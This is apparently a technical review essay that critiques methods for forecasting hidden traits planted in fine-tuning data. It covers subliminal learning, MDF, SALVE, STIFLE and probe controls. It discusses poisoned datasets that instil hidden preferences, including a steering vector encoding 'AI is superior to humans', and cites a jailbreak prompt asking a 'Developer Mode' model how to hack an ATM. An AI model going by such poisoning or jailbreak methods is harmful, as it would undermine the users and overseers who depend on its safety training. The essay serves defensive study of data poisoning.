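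GPT-4o failed on all four datasets, but a newer model given many examples did better. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, a commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples of each dataset and the post with the target blanked out. Claude tended to identify the countries and cities, but missed Reagan and Catholicism. When the post's authors told Claude only that the data might be poisoned, it was right about one dataset out of three and mistook the New York data for an attempt to promote hallucinations. So the text of at least two of the four datasets contains clues that a good reader can find. Number sequences are harder to read, and Anthropic reports that prompted classifiers did not reliably detect the traits in the original subliminal-learning data.

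A keyword score of zero means that the search found nothing in the data. Unlike MDF's numbers, it isn't a forecast that the trained model will never mention pandas. If we read it as one, it would be the second-best entry in the New York column, after the random vector's 0.8.

The random vector has a different problem. It drove all four rates to nearly zero, including New York's, which fell from 75.8% to 0.8%. An injection strong enough to stop the model from writing sensible answers would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues do not report the random vector's length or the α they used, so the comparison shows little about the direction of the dataset mean. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes a better comparison by rescaling its alternative vectors at every layer to the length of the mean-difference vector.

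### Two more models

Wang and colleagues repeated the panda and New York experiments on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. The keyword and GPT-4o baselines again stayed at zero.

| Share of answers naming the target (%) | Before | Fine-tuned | MDF forecast | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, panda | 1.6 | 63.4 | 23.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, New York | 15.2 | 17.4 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
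| Gemma 3 12B, panda | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, New York | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

On the larger Qwen model, the forecast for pandas is clearly useful as a warning. But the forecast increase is slightly larger for New York (23.4 points) than for pandas (21.6 points), even though the panda data had a huge effect and the New York data almost none. The Gemma results are too small to tell us much. The forecasts there are close to the outcomes in absolute terms, as Wang and colleagues say, but a forecast of no change would also have been within two points.

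MDF predicted the right direction in six of the eight cases across the three models. Predicting that every biased dataset raises the rate of its target would have been right in seven. MDF's average error was 28.2 points, compared with 31.4 for a forecast of no change.

### Forecasts from four examples

The mean does not need many examples. For the Reagan data, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of between 4 and 256 examples and injected the result at several strengths. These are some of the rates at which Qwen3-14B named Reagan, in per cent:

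| Examples averaged | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 |

The paper's best evidence for MDF is that adding the vector raises the rate and subtracting it lowers the rate, for every number of examples tried. If the vector only damaged the model, the effect would not normally depend on whether it was added or subtracted.

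Wang and colleagues present the result from four examples as a sign of efficiency, but it is also a little suspicious. A faint statistical trace spread over 8,747 filtered answers should be hard to find in four of them, and the forecast should improve with more data, but it barely does. The four examples and the other 8,743 mostly share a format, very short answers to everyday instructions, and the offset b that they share with all text. Perhaps pushing a model towards terse answers makes it more likely to answer with a famous name, or perhaps the Reagan data are political enough for it to show in any four rows.

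The existing datasets could separate these explanations. The Reagan, UK and New York data share the same teacher, type of prompt and instruction to be brief. If injecting the New York mean raised the rate of Reagan answers as much as injecting the Reagan mean, the vector would be carrying format rather than the hidden preference. Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

*PRISM* (2026) studied whether models fake good behaviour when they think someone is watching. The vector meant to represent faking raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests by 7.4 points per unit of strength, but a control vector built only from refusals raised it by 11.3.

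MDF also can't distinguish a small dataset from a large one, because averaging discards the number of examples. Its forecast from four examples is about the same as its forecast from 256, even though three passes of training on four examples would hardly produce a model that names Reagan 98% of the time.

### Cost

On a single A100 GPU, the comparison with LoRA training came out as follows.

| GPU time (seconds) | LoRA fine-tuning | MDF | MDF as a share |
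|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 2,519 | 449 | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 1,708 | 459 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B, panda | 7,371 | 708 | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, New York | 5,643 | 657 | 12% |

Wang and colleagues report that MDF uses about 20% of the resources of fine-tuning. This saving is not very important at the scale they tested. The longest run took about two hours on one GPU, so a team could train the model and test it directly, with no forecasting error. MDF would be more attractive when a team would rather not create the misaligned model at all, or for large training runs, though Wang and colleagues have not tested it on one.

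### The safety experiments

In the safety experiments, Wang and colleagues forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. These are requests written to get round a model's safety training, for instance by asking it to simulate a "Developer Mode" and then explain how to hack an ATM. They drew the prompts at random from the SafeEdit collection, sampled ten answers to each and used a classifier to judge the answers. They switched off the model's thinking mode because it made the outputs too long, and used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

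Two of the four training sets contained 100 harmless instructions each, from the data of He and colleagues. Only one of these touched on safety topics such as data security. The remaining two sets were the secure and insecure code from Betley and colleagues, with 6,000 examples each.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Instructions with safety topics | Instructions without safety topics | Secure code | Insecure code |
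|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.75 | 40.75 | 40.75 | 40.75 |
| Fine-tuned | 41.85 | 44.85 | 47.85 | 45.40 |
| MDF forecast | 47.25 | 52.10 | 45.05 | 44.85 |
| Random vector | 35.68 | 35.68 | 35.68 | 35.68 |

MDF predicted the right direction for all four datasets and ranked the riskier dataset first within each pair. However, it rated both instruction sets as more dangerous than both code sets, and training showed the opposite. Its average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

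Secure code made the model less safe than insecure code did, the opposite of what work on emergent misalignment would suggest. But Betley and colleagues asked ordinary questions and looked for malicious answers, while an attack prompt tests whether the model can still refuse. Training on six thousand examples of compliance, with no refusals, may weaken the habit of refusing whether or not the code is safe. These results, including the close forecast for insecure code (44.85 against 45.40), are therefore little evidence of whether MDF can forecast emergent misalignment.

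**Sampling error.** Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but the published rates allow a rough calculation, which is not in their paper. The smallest shift is the one from 40.75% to 41.85%, or 1.1 points. Each rate comes from 200 × 10 = 2,000 answers. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

√(0.4075 × 0.5925 / 2000 + 0.4185 × 0.5815 / 2000) ≈ 0.016,

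or 1.6 points. The shift is smaller than its own standard error, so it is compatible with no change and even with a small improvement.

The answers are also not fully independent, because ten answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this and describes them as a sliding scale. At the far end, where all ten answers to a prompt agree, each rate has only 200 independent observations, and the standard error would be 4.9 points if we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would lower the standard error, but that requires the individual results.

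By the generous calculation, the 7.1-point rise for secure code is well outside the error, and the 4.1-point rise for instructions without safety topics is moderately outside it. The 2.45-point gap between secure and insecure code is about one and a half standard errors and may be due to chance. The calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, which only repeated training could measure.

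So training seems to have changed little or nothing for the instructions with safety topics, and MDF's forecast of a 6.5-point rise was probably a false alarm.

**The sign of α.** If a dataset mean points towards unsafe behaviour, adding it should raise the rate of unsafe answers and subtracting it should lower the rate. Wang and colleagues tried both on the instruction data, where 40.75% is the rate with no injection:

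| Unsafe answers (%) | α = −3 | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety topics | 47.70 | 48.00 | 46.00 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 |
| Without safety topics | 36.55 | 40.35 | 41.00 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 |

For the data with safety topics, subtracting the mean made the model as unsafe as adding it, so the vector's direction evidently did not matter. The published forecast of 47.25% must reflect something else, most likely that strong steering with either sign interferes with refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) similarly found that steering with vectors built for harmless purposes can lead a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The random vector lowered the unsafe rate, so not all steering has this effect, but that vector's length is unknown. The reversed mean is the better control because it has exactly the same length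 as the mean.

For the data without safety topics, the sign did matter. Adding the mean at α = 2 raised the rate by 11.35 points, and subtracting it left the rate almost unchanged.

We can correct the forecasts using the reversed vector. Half the difference between the rates at α = 2 and α = −2 is the part of the effect that depends on the direction. This is −0.4 points for the data with safety topics and +5.9 for the data without, which would give forecasts of 40.4% and 46.6%. The fine-tuned models' actual rates were 41.85% and 44.85%, so both corrected forecasts are much closer than the published ones. Two cases examined after the fact don't prove that the correction works, but it requires only one more round of answers and would be easy to test on new data.

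Wang and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They point out that the forecasts vary systematically with α, and that the data with safety topics produced both less harm and a lower forecast. The forecast for that data was lower at α = 1 and α = 2, but higher at every usable negative value.

### Choosing the scaling coefficient

Every forecast depends on α, and Wang and colleagues describe how they choose it in two ways. In the main text, they try values between 0 and 8 and "select the best result as our prediction." In the appendix, they take the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. If "best" meant closest to the fine-tuned model, choosing α would require output from the fine-tuned model, which the method is supposed to predict.

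The numbers fit the appendix better. For both instruction datasets, the published forecast uses α = 2, the last whole number before the text collapses. The forecasts at α = 1, 43.25% and 46.90%, would have been closer to the actual results, so these numbers give no sign that anyone picked α to match the outcome.

Using the largest workable α is reasonable for detection. The hidden signal is weak and mixed up with the data's intended content, so amplifying it makes it easier to see, and the point at which a model breaks down differs between models and tasks. But this choice has no basis as a way of estimating how much a behaviour will change. The largest workable α depends on how much disturbance the model tolerates, which is unrelated to the learning rate, number of steps and amount of data that the effect of training depends on. It is therefore unsurprising that MDF forecast a rise of about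 12 points for both pandas and Reagan, when the real rises were 17 and 89.

Calibrating α might fix this. Researchers could fine-tune a model on several datasets, find the α that best reproduces the results, and use that value to forecast the effects of held-out datasets. If one value worked across datasets under the same training recipe, that would be evidence that MDF can forecast magnitude. The experiments so far include too few datasets to test this.

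### Small shifts set to zero

In the preference experiments, Wang and colleagues also apply a threshold, because any fine-tuning moves a model's preferences slightly and they do not want this drift to hide larger shifts. If training moved a rate by less than the threshold, they report the original rate. If an MDF forecast differs from the original rate by less than the threshold, they count the forecast as unsuccessful and report zero.

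This explains the last rows of the first table, where fine-tuning on normal panda data leaves the rate at exactly its starting value, 13.4%, but the MDF forecast is 0.0%. That 0.0% means "no notable change", not a rate of zero. In the New York column, training on the normal data lowered the rate from 75.8% to 0.8%, so a forecast of no notable change was badly wrong, even though 0.0 and 0.8 look nearly identical.

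Because of the threshold, the table also doesn't show how far the mean of a normal dataset moves the answers, which is the most informative number in the experiment. Wang and colleagues don't give the threshold's value and say that it varies between models and tasks. Since they report the UK's real shift of 5.8 points, the threshold for that case must be lower than 5.8. A normal dataset could still have moved a rate by five points and appear in the table as zero, next to a biased dataset that moved it by 7.2 and appears as 83.0. The raw numbers would show whether MDF separates biased data from normal data or only divides a continuous range at the threshold.

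No threshold applies to the safety results. Even a two-point threshold would turn the 1.1-point rise for the data with safety topics into "no change". The safety experiments also included no dataset that Wang and colleagues expected to be neutral, so they don't measure how often MDF raises a false alarm.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasts based on reading the data, handles small shifts more openly. It counts a behaviour as having emerged only if a paired test across 200 questions finds a significant rise over the starting model and the rise exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that same model. Both checks could be applied to MDF, with the drift measured both by training on normal data and by injecting that data's mean activation at the same α. Chen and colleagues did not run MDF because many of their target models are proprietary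 and do not expose their activations. Wang and colleagues name the same restriction as a limit of their method.

### Mixed datasets and unknown behaviours

Every example in the biased datasets came from the biased teacher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why a few examples were enough, and that a mixture of normal and biased examples would be harder. If only 5% of the examples carry the trait, α would have to be 20 times larger to inject the same amount of it. For the unmixed data α was about 2, so the mixture would need about 40, but the model's output stops making sense at 3. The offset b causes this limit, and it does not shrink when biased examples are mixed with normal ones.

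Subtracting the mean of normal data first would remove most of the offset and leave more room to amplify the remainder. The obvious experiment is to dilute the Reagan data in steps with normal answers to the same kinds of prompts, fine-tune on each mixture, and compare the proportion at which the forecast fails with the proportion at which the training effect disappears. If the training effect persists at dilutions where the forecast fails, MDF would pass some dangerous datasets as safe.

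A user of MDF also has to know what to ask, because, as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out, the method forecasts only the types of unintended behaviour that the user already has in mind. Wang and colleagues asked about leaders when they injected the Reagan data and about animals when they injected the panda data. A team with an unfamiliar dataset would have to test a long list of questions, at 450 seconds or more per behaviour if the timings above are typical. With hundreds of questions, even a low rate of false alarms would produce several, and the published results are not enough to estimate that rate.

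## Whether a hidden trait shows in activations before training

MDF can forecast a hidden preference only if the frozen model's activations on the data contain some trace of it. Wang and colleagues found such a trace in ordinary text, but Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found none in lists of numbers. Both results may well be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

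### A city's name in the logit lens

Wang and colleagues drew 200 random examples from the biased New York data and 200 from the normal data. They ran both sets through Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B, applied the logit lens at each layer, and recorded the log-probability of the tokens in "New York City". Then they subtracted the log-probability for the normal data from that for the New York data at the 2nd, 8th, 64th and last tokens of the text.

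The difference was close to zero at early positions and grew later in the text. Activations on the biased data therefore leaned towards the city's name, even though filters had removed references to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal builds up as the model processes the text, and that it does not come from surface meaning or noise.

The near-zero difference at the start is weak evidence for this. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the second token depends only on the first two tokens, which would normally belong to the fixed opening of every prompt. The difference there would be just as small even if the biased set consisted of articles about Manhattan.

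A simpler explanation is that the model picked up the meaning of the text. Some answers in the New York data praise public transit, and "New York City" is a likelier continuation after such a passage than after an arithmetic problem. If the effect were specific to New York, the log-probabilities of "Chicago" and "London" should rise less, but Wang and colleagues don't report results for other names. In one biased example, the answer to a question about a rhyme scheme is "AAB", which is too short to have a 64th token. The measurement at that position presumably comes from longer answers, which have more room for content that hints at New York.

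A difference in log-probability is also a poor measure of how likely the word has become. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds 2.3 to the log-probability, as does a rise from 5% to 50%. In these two models, the trace poorly predicted the effect of training. Training sharply lowered how often Qwen3-14B named New York and barely raised how often Gemma did.

Wang and colleagues report the logit-lens measurement only for New York. The panda data would have made a better test, because it consists of number lists and has a matching set of normal lists.

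### Number lists from prompted and steered teachers

Hadley and Gultepe worked with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave their teachers a favourite animal in two ways. A prompted teacher had a system prompt saying that it loved the animal. A steered teacher instead had a vector added to its activations at one layer while it wrote. To build the vector for cats, they asked the unmodified model to talk about cats, recorded the activation at the start of its reply, and subtracted the average over 55 animals.

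Each teacher continued number sequences until it had produced 30,000 valid lists of integers below 1,000. Students fine-tuned with LoRA on these lists acquired the preference from both kinds of teacher.

To see whether anyone could have known this in advance, Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 from the unbiased model through the frozen model. They subtracted one mean activation from the other, which removes the shared offset that MDF leaves in. They then checked the result in three ways:

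- It had no correlation with the vector that had steered the teacher.
- Decoding it into tokens gave nothing related to the animal.
- Injecting it into the model did not change the model's favourite animal in any coherent way.

They repeated the checks with gradients. For each list, they computed how the loss on the numbers would change with the activation at the chosen layer, then averaged the results. In Gemma, the average gradient for each steered dataset clearly correlated with the right animal's vector, and injecting that gradient moderately shifted the model's preferences towards the animal. In Llama, the correlation was weaker and the injection had no coherent effect. The gradients were too faint to decode into animal words in either model. For data from prompted teachers, neither the activations nor the gradients decoded into anything readable, and injecting them had no effect.

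Hadley and Gultepe also froze the model and trained a single vector on the lists instead of a LoRA adapter. This vector produced the preference even more strongly than LoRA did on steered data, but it failed on prompted data.

A teacher model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and a careful reader could in principle find that link. The link between cats and certain numbers could also be a meaningless accident of the model's weights. To distinguish these cases, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. In Gemma, the noise had a standard deviation equal to 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation. In Llama, they used 15% and added no noise to the attention weights. They reasoned that noise would drown out meaningful links but add accidental ones.

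Transfer became stronger, with the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama across ten random seeds. This fits the accidental explanation, though noise might also make a model's preferences easier to shift by any kind of training. Fine-tuning noisy and clean copies on open praise of cats would test that. Hadley and Gultepe say the result doesn't prove that noise carries the trait in an unmodified model.

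If the links are accidental, the negative result for activations is unsurprising. The frozen model's activations on a list of numbers represent numbers and need not point towards cats. Blank and colleagues give a compatible account, in which a steering vector has some effects related to its meaning and others specific to the model, and filtering the data removes only the effects related to meaning.

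The study covers only two models, neither of them large. Most of its experiments use eight animals, and results vary widely between them. The activation test used 512 of the 30,000 lists available for each animal, so a fainter trace might appear in a larger sample.

### Why gradients can contain what activations lack

Suppose a teacher steered towards cats writes the digit 7 slightly more often than the unbiased model would. When the frozen model reads the teacher's lists, its mean activation moves a little towards its activation for sevens. To connect this shift to cats, one would have to know that steering this particular model towards cats produces sevens.

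The gradient instead shows which changes to the activation would have made the written digit more likely. Adding the cat vector is one such change, because adding it led the teacher to write that digit. The gradient should therefore have a component along the cat vector.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, make this precise. (They are not the Chens behind persona vectors or *Alignment Forecasting*.) Let v be the teacher's vector, K the matrix of rates at which the next-token scores change with the activation, and p₀ and p_T the next-token probabilities of the frozen model and the teacher. Averaged over the tokens the teacher might write, the negative gradient at one position is

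−g = Kᵀ(p_T − p₀) ≈ KᵀΛK v,

where Λ is a matrix computed from p₀ that converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities. Averaging KᵀΛK over positions gives a matrix F, the Fisher information, so the average negative gradient is about Fv.

F can stretch and tilt a vector v but can't reverse it, because v · Fv is never negative. So with a weakly steered teacher and enough data, the gradient can't point against the trait. This isn't guaranteed for the difference between two mean activations.

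But the tilt can be large. For example, if F multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 0.1, then v = (1, 3) becomes Fv = (9, 0.3), which has a cosine of only 0.35 with v. More data would make the estimate of Fv more accurate, but wouldn't bring Fv any closer to v.

Repeated gradient steps bring the estimate closer. In the toy example, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is (0.9, 0.03) after one step and about (1.0, 1.9) after 100 steps, with a cosine of 0.99. The second coordinate takes longer because changing it has little effect on the numbers the model writes.

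In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Chen and colleagues trained the student's vector on the teacher's full next-token probabilities and recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. When they used only the tokens the teacher had written, which is normally all that someone auditing a dataset has, recovery was much less accurate even with tens of thousands of lists. Sampling adds a small error to the gradient, and the repeated steps that restore the weak coordinates also amplify the error in them.

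MDF needs a prior guess at the trait, but a trait can be identified without one. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) froze the student's weights and trained vectors on 10,000 number lists from steered teachers. In four models, the trained vectors had high cosine similarity to the teachers' vectors. They then injected each recovered vector at increasing strengths while the model answered neutral questions such as "Who are you?", and asked GPT-4o to guess from the answers what the vector meant. One teacher's vector encoded the statement "AI is superior to humans", and at a suitable strength Qwen's answers repeated that statement.

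Like Hadley and Gultepe, they could not recover the trait from prompted teachers this way. A system prompt alters activations at every layer and feeds into attention, so a single added vector may be a poor substitute for it, though how poor is disputed. Blank and colleagues found that one vector captured most of a prompt's effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and that gradients on data from a teacher prompted to love cats had a small component along it. The studies used different models and vectors. Blank and colleagues compared the gradients with the shift caused by the system prompt itself, which is the natural target for prompted data. A component that small might also be measurable as a cosine but too weak to read or steer with.

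### Possible reasons for the clash

The most plausible reason is the type of data. Ordinary sentences can suggest New York without naming it, and the frozen model has learned what such sentences are usually about. This would also explain why the New York data, unlike most number lists, affect several different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings. A signal that affects unrelated models presumably depends on something they share, such as the meanings of words. If this explanation is right, the logit lens on the panda lists should show little or no rise for "panda".

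Knowing the target word explains less, because Hadley and Gultepe used the same kind of prior knowledge when they compared activations directly with the vector for the right animal, and they found no correlation. Knowing the word does make the logit lens more sensitive. A word can become ten times more likely and still rank thousands of places below the top, so their list of top tokens would not show the increase.

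The kind of teacher does not explain the conflicting results either. Wang and colleagues' data came from prompted teachers, while the negative result for activations came from steered teachers, whose traits the other methods recovered more easily.

Wang and colleagues saw the difference grow towards the end of the text, so averaging over all tokens could dilute it. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect dilution in number lists too. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving one would write the same digit at most positions. They differ at a few "divergence tokens", where several digits are about equally likely and the teacher's preference can change which one it writes. According to Nief and colleagues, masking these tokens during fine-tuning eliminates subliminal learning.

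If one token in 20 were a divergence token, averaging over all tokens would shrink the activation shift at those positions twentyfold. Using only the last token might be no better, since it may not be a divergence token. Comparing activations only at divergence tokens would be a fairer test, but finding them requires the teacher, or at least a guess at its preference.

Wang and colleagues used larger models than Hadley and Gultepe, and nobody has run both measurements on the same model. Results can conflict even for a single model. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students named the prompted teacher's animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe trained on three times as many lists, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

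### Where fine-tuning puts the trait

Activations on the training data may also be the wrong ones to examine. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number lists, then switched the LoRA adapter on at some tokens and off at others while the model answered questions. Most of the learned preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere else. When the system prompt was empty, the preference depended instead on the chat-format markers, the only other tokens common to training and testing.

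These tokens come before the training example. The frozen model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same here for every dataset in that format, whether a cat-loving or an owl-loving teacher wrote the numbers. Averaging them therefore can't distinguish the datasets. Gradients at these tokens can distinguish them, because the loss on the later numbers depends on what the model computed at the earlier tokens. Blank and colleagues measured their gradients at such a position, just before the response begins.

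The dependence on these tokens also makes the preference fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students of a wolf-loving teacher with one system prompt and tested them with others. At LoRA rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in these percentages of answers:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
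| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

With the same kind of data and the same base model, the result ranged from 0.9% to 97.9% depending on two short system prompts. A forecast for this model would need to specify both prompts.

Subliminal learning doesn't seem to strictly require low-rank training, though the training recipe still matters a great deal. Nief and colleagues call it a LoRA artifact because it disappeared under full fine-tuning, but Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer from steered teachers under full fine-tuning. They also cite a 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. The evidence on plain stochastic gradient descent is mixed. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer with it, but Blank and colleagues had found it insufficient and could not replicate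 a third team's similar positive result.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

A prompt might reproduce what a prompted teacher did even if a single vector can't. Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts developed this idea into SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that would make the frozen model most likely to write the training data. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt fits better on average than the teacher's own.

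The search has three steps:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt's tokens would go, and optimise them by gradient descent on the training data. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often describes the optimised vectors in ordinary language.
3. Build the description sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, use each candidate as a real system prompt, and keep the four that best predict 256 training examples.

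Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. A lower loss in the table means the prompt makes held-out lists more likely.

| System prompt | Loss on held-out lists | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by LARGO, an earlier method of the same kind | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
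| Found by GBDA, a gradient search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – |
| Found by OPRO, with GPT-5.4-mini proposing prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". With SALVE's prompts as system prompts, the model named the right animal 88% of the time. OPRO's language model was given examples of the data and the scores of earlier prompts but no gradients, and its prompts fitted the data worse than Qwen's default prompt. GBDA's prompts fitted almost as well as SALVE's but were gibberish. So gradients alone were not enough, and SALVE also needed the model's ability to put the optimised vectors into words.

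SALVE also reliably recovered the animal from datasets generated by two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but students trained on those datasets with the usual recipe hardly changed. As forecasts for that recipe, these detections would be false alarms. The Llama students did acquire the preference when Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. SALVE therefore detects what the data contain, but whether a student learns it depends partly on the training recipe.

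SALVE also works on preference data. Logit-Linear Selection, a method from other researchers, selects the existing response pairs for which a system prompt most increases the teacher's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used it with prompts for sycophancy and for an evil AI, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for each trait. The pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO training on them strengthened it, even in models unrelated to the teacher.

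SALVE was run three times on each selected set with each of five student models. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change behaviour, and a second model checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every student model, at least one run produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. On randomly chosen pairs, success rates were nearly always close to zero, which suggests that false alarms are uncommon.

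However, the recovered prompts can contain invented details. One from the sycophancy data combined a promise to give only compliments with a statement about being judgmental about carbs. Researchers had also planted all the hidden traits. On a company's real dataset, the single best prompt might describe the most obvious effect, such as a change of format, and leave out a weaker one.

### Finding a trait shared by several datasets

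STIFLE, an auditing method from Egan and colleagues, compares the weight updates from several of a teacher's datasets. It doesn't require a guess at the trait or a model that can describe it. The method assumes that the teacher's trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills taught vary between datasets.

Suppose four training runs move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6, 0 and 4 along a direction for some skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 3 for the skill, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.005 and 5, so dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill. In general, the estimated trait direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, rescaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average weight update and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets.

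Egan and colleagues generated ten kinds of data, including number lists, code, news summaries and lists of minerals, from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with animal preferences. For each kind they tested, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the weight update of the model trained on the held-out kind. They report that in every case, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the preference and preserved performance on the task.

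To find out what the direction represented, they subtracted several times more of it than the update contained. The model then mentioned the animal when asked about its favourite animal, its least favourite animal and unrelated matters such as the capital of France, which revealed the topic. One might have expected an aversion to the animal instead. At still higher strengths, the output became incoherent.

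STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to inspect the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, with rank-8 adapters and the same trait prompt for every task. The method also wouldn't work on a single dataset split into ten parts, because the intended skill would be as consistent across the parts as the hidden trait.

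## What a probe or a steering effect can establish

Researchers who look for a trait in a dataset's activations may decode it, correlate it with a known direction or inject it and watch the answers. The results bear on three separate claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

- **Decodable:** the activations contain enough information to recover the property. To show this, train a probe on some examples and test it on others, including examples from different sources.
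- **Used:** the model's behaviour depends on the property. To show this, remove the property from the activations and check that behaviour changes more than it does after an unrelated removal of similar size.
- **Learned:** training on the dataset will strengthen the behaviour. To show this, fine-tune one copy of the model on the dataset and another on a matched dataset without the property, then compare them.

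No claim on this list implies the next. When Wang and colleagues injected the mean of the New York data into Qwen3-14B, the model named the city more often, but fine-tuning on the same data made it name the city far less often.

### Controls for probes

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn a labelling task that the model's activations do little to solve. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

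| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because it gives a word the same random label every time, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences.

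*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to current models. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

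A similar control would work for a probe that distinguishes biased from normal datasets. Researchers could shuffle the two labels among examples of the same length and format, then retrain the probe. If it does as well as before, length and format alone can explain its accuracy.

### Probes outside their training data

A probe that is accurate on held-out examples from its training source may still fail on examples from other sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B using one collection of malicious questions was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts, but only 7.5% and 15.2% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sources.

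Those two collections contain only harmful requests, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the collapse. It explains less well the result of a second experiment, in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". On one collection, the Llama probe classified only 20.6% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, this rose to 96.0%. The probe had learned the phrasing of the malicious prompts in its training data.

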